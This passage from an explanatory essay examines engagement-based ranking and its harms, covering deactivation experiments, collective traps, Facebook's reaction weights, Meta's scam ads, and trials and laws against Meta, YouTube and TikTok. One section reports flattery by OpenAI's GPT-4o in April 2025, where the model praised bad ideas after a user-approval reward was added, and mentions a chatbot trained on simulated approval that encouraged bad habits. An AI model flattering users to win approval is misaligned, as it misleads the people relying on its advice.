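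4. A third of each month's reduction carries over to the next. The total reduction grows from 30 minutes to 40, then 43, and settles at 45 minutes, or 30% of use.

The third step matters because people who don't recognise their self-control problems won't set limits to deal with them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of these problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. Leaving this out of the model would make its estimate too low.

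On the other hand, some participants may have set limits because they were curious about the feature or thought the researchers wanted them to. The estimate also assumes that the person who sets the limit knows better than the person who later wants to keep scrolling, as Kleinberg and colleagues assumed of the reflective self. Some of the reported benefits support this assumption. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that participants said they were less likely to lose sleep, or to use their phones to procrastinate or distract themselves from anxiety.

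In June 2026 the three economists repeated the estimate of roughly a third in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*. The brief draws on a single experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### What a free service is worth

People want a lot of money to give up social media, which may seem odd if they use it more than they would like. Economists measure what customers gain from a product by its *consumer surplus*, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. For a free service, the surplus is its whole value to the user.

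Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured how much people value Facebook and other digital services in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*. They offered people money to give up a service for a set period, and some participants actually had to do so to collect the money. An earlier version of the paper concluded that digital goods had created large gains in well-being that gross domestic product does not count.

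These valuations include benefits that questions about mood don't measure, such as having a place to sell old furniture or, as in the 2018 experiment, keeping up with the news.

But the same experiment gives a reason to doubt the valuations. Suppose someone asks for $100 to give up Facebook for a month, then afterwards would accept $80 to do it again. If the first price was higher because of habit, or because they overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, the usual method overstates the surplus. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues drew this conclusion from the fall in valuations. The person could also have found a substitute, in which case the original price may have been right at the time.

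### When everyone would rather quit together

People may also want to be paid to leave a platform because everyone else is still on it. In this invented example, a student compares three situations by their value in dollars a month.

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app, including the student | −10 |
| Everyone except the student uses it | −50 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 |

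The student dislikes the app but would dislike being left out even more. They would need at least $40 a month to quit alone, but would pay up to $10 a month for everyone to quit. On a campus of 1,000 such students, the usual method would put the app's consumer surplus at $40,000 a month, but the students are $10,000 a month worse off than they would be if the campus didn't have the app.

The usual method holds everyone else's use of the app fixed. It therefore counts the $40 as a benefit of the app, although the student is mostly paying to avoid a harm that exists only because others use it.

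Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea on TikTok and Instagram in experiments with real incentives and, according to a 2026 policy brief on the work, more than 1,000 college students. Both platforms had positive value by the usual measure, but negative value when the researchers included the effects on people who don't use them. Brookings (2026) reports that almost all the users would pay to keep their access as things stood, yet many wished the platforms did not exist.

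Each student in the example correctly judges that using the app is better than being the only one without it. None of them lacks self-control, so a screen-time limit would not help. The platform's logs would look the same if the students loved the app.

The result may not apply to other users. Students on one campus share a social life, so each would miss a lot by being the only one offline, but they could easily meet in person if an app disappeared. Someone who uses Instagram to keep up with cousins abroad might lose much more if it closed.

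If many users are in such a trap, experiments in which people leave one at a time understate how much they would gain by leaving together. In the example, a student who quit alone would be $40 worse off before any payment, which would make the app seem good for them.

### Removing a platform removes more than its ranking

Deactivating Facebook removes the ranking of the feed, but also friends' photos, groups, news and ads, and the experiment measures only the total effect. An improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that the ranking makes people 0.16 SD worse off while everything else on Facebook makes them 0.10 SD better off. It could also mean that the ranking is harmless and all the harm comes from seeing friends' holiday photos.

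A platform can apparently harm people even if it has no ranked feed. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then.

Ranking could also have a larger effect than the deactivation results suggest, because people who left Facebook or Instagram spent much of the time this freed on other apps, including YouTube and TikTok, which also rank by predicted engagement. If such ranking is equally harmful on every app, switching from one to another would hide most of the harm.

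The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use has the same limitation, since people also struggle to stop watching television, which shows everyone the same programmes. Experiments that change only the feed test the effect of ranking more directly, but have so far found no clear effect on well-being. Researchers could randomly give people different feeds and then offer them all screen-time limits. If people with the engagement-ranked feed set stricter limits, that would be evidence that the ranking itself makes it harder to stop.

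## Company documents, investigations and trials

Leaked files, court exhibits and sworn testimony reveal some findings that companies would rather not publish. Staff wrote the files for colleagues, so they were sometimes frank about what a ranking was meant to do and what it was doing, but the people who release the files usually want to support an argument.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

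In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on files copied by former employee Frances Haugen, that staff had also hoped to reverse a decline in commenting and posting during 2017.

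The new ranking objective was a weighted sum of predicted reactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how the two people were connected.

Staff soon saw side effects, and researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they now posted more attacks because attacks reached more people. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The complaint is valuable evidence of how creators adapt to a ranking, though it relies on the parties' own account of why they changed.

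The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes starting in 2017. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight to one and a half likes and then, in September 2020, to zero.

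An invented example shows what such a cut can do. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.2% chance of leaving a substantial comment on it. The same user has a 6% chance of liking a post attacking immigrants, a 2% chance of giving it an angry reaction and a 0.6% chance of leaving a substantial comment. The table gives the scores of both posts, multiplied by 100, if only the angry weight changes.

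| Weight of an angry reaction | Friend's photo | Attack on immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 27 |
| 0 | 26 | 24 |

Even at zero, the attack gets three-quarters of its points from comments, many of which may be furious.

According to the Post, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence after Facebook last cut the weight it gave to angry reactions, and they were no less active on the site. If so, that weight had caused harm without increasing people's use of Facebook.

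Facebook's feed also favoured posts that were predicted to be reshared many times. In another fix, staff stopped this for political and health posts. After a meeting in 2020, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would noticeably reduce "meaningful social interactions", the company's own measure of engagement.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but not to its own researchers' narrower complaint that the formula promoted bad posts over better ones. The files don't show whether users were worse off overall, and the company's own survey had found no effect on well-being.

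### Meta's scam ads

The case of scam ads on Meta's platforms is the closest to the click auction. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraud, and Meta banned only those rated at 95% or higher. If those estimates were calibrated, nine in ten of the advertisers rated at 90% were frauds, and the rule let them all stay. But Meta made advertisers it suspected of fraud pay more to win an auction.

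Suppose Meta subtracts such a penalty from the bid, as Abrams and Schwarz propose for hidden costs. In an invented example, a scammer bids $3 a click, an honest shop bids $2, and 2% of users would click each ad.

| Penalty per click | Winner | Price per click | Platform earns per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | scammer | $2.00 | 4 cents |
| $0.50 | scammer | $2.50 | 5 cents |
| $0.90 | scammer | $2.90 | 5.8 cents |
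| $1.50 | honest shop | $1.50 | 3 cents |

If the penalty on a suspected scammer is small, the ad still runs and the platform earns more from it. Defrauded users get none of that extra income. A penalty large enough to drive the scammer out protects users but loses the platform money. Whether Meta gained overall depends on how many scammers the penalty drove out. Meta said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue.

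The documents also said that people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta personalises ads according to users' interests. Choosing ads by predicted clicks would have this effect, since someone who has clicked on one fake investment scheme is probably more likely to click on another, and so the people most at risk of losing money are shown the most scam ads.

Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. This limit is unusually direct evidence of a company weighing harm to users against ad revenue.

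Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not supply a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 6% a year later.

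US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked federal regulators to investigate. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over the ads. The complaint does not prove its allegations, but the lawsuit can force Meta to produce the documents that Reuters did not see.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage bad habits. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and people soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and endorsing doubtful decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

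In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that it trains its models on several reward signals at once and had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weights matter here just as they do in a feed. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the chance of a thumbs-up is added with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer ranks higher, by 1.10 to 1.05, but with a weight of 1 the flattering answer does, by 1.5 to 1.4.

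OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the figures. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add such tests and treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

OpenAI's admission is credible because it was embarrassing. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past chats. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model that had every change except the new reward. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising can't explain the episode.

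### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Kaley, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She told a Los Angeles jury that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She said this had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts.

Her lawyers argued that features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her. They had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that social media was the cause of her problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The jurors had to disregard the posts and videos she had seen, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

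This limits what we can learn about ranking from the case, because a ranking objective affects people mainly through the posts it selects. A jury that has to ignore the posts can consider whether a feed should ever end, but it can hardly judge whether a different order would have been better for her.

Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media. According to its data, Kaley had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of one minute a day.

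On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding "malice, oppression or fraud". The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and were not unanimous.

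Meta and YouTube have both appealed the verdict. A Meta spokesperson said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal on 15 July.

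### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The case had two parts: a jury trial about deception and a trial before Judge Bryan Biedscheid about whether Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

The New Mexico jury gave its verdict the day before the Los Angeles jury and imposed a penalty of $375 million. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury reached that figure. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors arrived at 75,000 and applied the maximum of $5,000 to each. Instagram had about 195,000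 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, so the jury's number is large but not absurd. It is a count of people Meta misled, some of whom may not have been harmed.

#### What Meta's staff had recorded

Biedscheid issued his own findings on 6 August. He concluded that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these had harmed teenagers. Several of the exhibits bear directly on ranking and notifications:

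- In a 2018 report, staff described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".
- A presentation from May 2020 had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and then to less time spent.
- In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. For 7.4%, this included use at hours that probably cut into sleep.
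- In June 2023 researchers wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

The arrows in the 2020 presentation don't match Facebook's year-long test, in which people who got fewer notifications ended up using the site more. Staff may have been considering only short-term effects. Arvind Narayanan, the state's expert on algorithms, testified that Meta usually ran short experiments. He said the company could instead measure value over longer periods and ask users more often what they valued.

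The most disturbing evidence concerned recommendations of other users, which most research on feeds leaves out. In a June 2019 test, staff found that teenagers owned 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. An employee wrote in 2020 that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

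No engineer needs to intend this. If a man follows children's accounts, a model that predicts whom he will follow next will suggest more children's accounts. Arturo Béjar, who had run a safety team at Meta, told the court that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", whatever the interest is. The prediction may be perfectly accurate, and its accuracy is dangerous because it helps him find children. No measure of his satisfaction would reveal the harm, because it falls on the children.

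#### Did social media cause the harm?

The state's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 survey of the state's pupils to estimate how much of their poor mental health was due to social media. Epidemiologists call the result an *attributable fraction*, the share of cases that would not exist without the exposure. A standard formula for it is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

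where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times more common the problem is among them. Suppose 60% of teenagers use social media heavily and depression is 1.4 times as common among heavy users. The fraction is then 0.24/1.24, or 19%. But this treats the whole difference as an effect of social media. If half of it arises because depressed teenagers scroll more, R should be 1.2, and the fraction falls to 11%.

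Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded and also relied on published studies. He concluded that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He put the share at 26% among those with symptoms of depression.

These effects are much larger than those found in experiments on adults. If 20% of teenagers have symptoms of depression and severity follows a bell curve, removing 26% of the cases would require an average improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, which would remove about 8% of the cases. Both estimates could be right, because children may be more vulnerable and Ward measured years of exposure to every platform. But adjusting a survey, unlike running an experiment, doesn't rule out the possibility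 that depression came first.

Meta's experts said that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including testimony from a child psychiatrist, school staff and state health officials. He also thought that, even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of Meta's methods.

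Teenagers' other troubles and their use of other apps did not help Meta's case. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares Judge Biedscheid's reasoning to the rule that someone who injures a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury. Under New Mexico law, something can be a cause of harm without being the only cause. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram, but Biedscheid considered Meta's platforms "unique in their emphasis on interpersonal relationships", as The Indian Express' *Why a US court ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion* notes.

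#### A remedy that leaves the ranking alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, which brought the total to $942 million. For five years, Meta must also change how it treats people under 18 in New Mexico. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* lists a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, a ban on push notifications at night and during school hours, and hidden like counts. Meta may no longer recommend minors' accounts to anyone.

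The last rule changes one recommender, but the ranking of posts, infinite scroll and autoplay stay as they were. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he could not order changes to these features. Rawveg's critical essay *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026) points out how strange it is that the judge found the design had harmed children and made Meta pay for the consequences, yet left the core of the design in place.

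A limit of 90 hours a month is also generous, at about three hours a day. It would restrict the heaviest users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. Meta would have the same reason as before to make each hour engaging for everyone under the limit.

Meta said it would appeal. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our record of protecting teens online". In a separate case in October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading people about the privacy of their data (Associated Press, *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users*, 2026). That judgment did not concern how Meta ranks posts.

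### Tennessee and the August settlement

When Tennessee's case against Meta opened in Nashville on 27 July 2026, the state's lawyers told the jury that the company had kept autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll on Instagram to hold teenagers there as long as possible and show them more ads. Reuters' *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury* describes an internal document from 2017 in which product managers wrote that such features "are inherently at odds with well-being". The managers had also said that the company needed to warn the public.

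Lawyers made the claim about ads in an opening statement. The 2017 document is evidence that managers knew of a conflict with well-being, but weaker evidence that Meta kept the features because of advertising.

Kevin Huff, for Meta, said these documents proved that the company was looking for problems so that it could fix them. A safety executive testified that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm, who opened the defence, said that protecting children also protects Meta's bottom line, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Google's engineers had made the same argument about showing fewer ads and had published measurements to support it.

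Tennessee's claims ended without a jury decision, in an August settlement that brings the state more than $750 million, according to Hall (2026) in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*.

The settlement covered nearly every state, though not New Mexico or Florida. It also stopped a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement in Texas.

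NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that people under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Young users will also be able to choose a feed that Meta has not personalised. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information.

Of these terms, only the optional feed changes how posts are ranked, and it may not reach many people. Few users touch such settings, and the states had accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" feature that hardly any teenagers used. The time limit should have a larger effect because it applies unless a parent objects.

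Under the terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more if its competitors YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. This condition makes sense given the deactivation experiments, in which people who gave up Instagram did not spend less time on their phones. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a rule for one company may shift scrolling to other apps without reducing it, and Meta loses the ad views either way.

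### What a verdict proves

The Los Angeles jury decided that two companies had been negligent and that this was a substantial factor in the harm to one woman, Kaley. The New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken a law against deceiving consumers, which is a separate question from how much harm its products do. Neither jury had to compare engagement ranking with any other ranking, such as date order, and no witness could have told them how Kaley would have fared with a different feed.

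Kaley is also a poor guide to the average user. Her case was picked at random, but from a pool of legal claims by people who believed that social media had badly hurt them.

The average effect of a feed can also be a poor guide to its effect on one plaintiff. Suppose a feed severely harms 1% of its users, lowering their well-being by two standard deviations, and has no effect on the rest. Average well-being then falls by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for almost any of the experiments on feeds to detect. A jury could therefore be right that a feed harmed one plaintiff even if an experiment with thousands of participants correctly found no measurable average effect.

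*Lessons from New Mexico* (Calvert, 2026) raises another objection, arguing that states should not use nuisance law to make judges redesign services whose business is speech. Unlike polluted air, Meta's platforms have benefits. Biedscheid himself found that they help people keep in touch with their families, give isolated minorities a community and bring customers to small businesses. A court that orders changes for everyone under 18 therefore affects teenagers who benefit from the platforms as well as those who are harmed. Meta had warned in April that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico, a warning that Torrez called a publicity stunt.

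Nearly all the damaging exhibits exist because Meta paid people to study its users. A company that expects a jury to read its findings has a reason to stop doing such research, and outsiders couldn't easily replace it. Requiring companies to do the research, or letting an auditor see the data as in the August settlement, would weaken the incentive to stop.

I would put little weight on the size of the awards in either direction. The $6 million for Kaley is trivial to these companies, and even $17 billion is close to Meta's profit for a single quarter. The documents and testimony matter more, and they remain informative even if an appeals court throws out the verdicts on legal grounds.

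### Laws aimed at the feed itself

In 2024 California passed SB 976, which imposes a kind of limit that Biedscheid would not. The law bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", broadly one that selects posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it as a restriction on speech.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the main provisions while the case continued, but it blocked a rule on hiding like counts. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed is the platform's own speech depends on how the feed works. In an earlier case the US Supreme Court had likewise left open the status of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A company that insists its feed simply gives people what they click on therefore has a harder time claiming that the ranking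 expresses its own views. The litigation continued into 2026.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular person was harmed. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change the recommender.

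TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. The findings are preliminary, so the company can reply before any decision. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a regulator made a platform change its recommender for a whole country, researchers could observe how creators respond.
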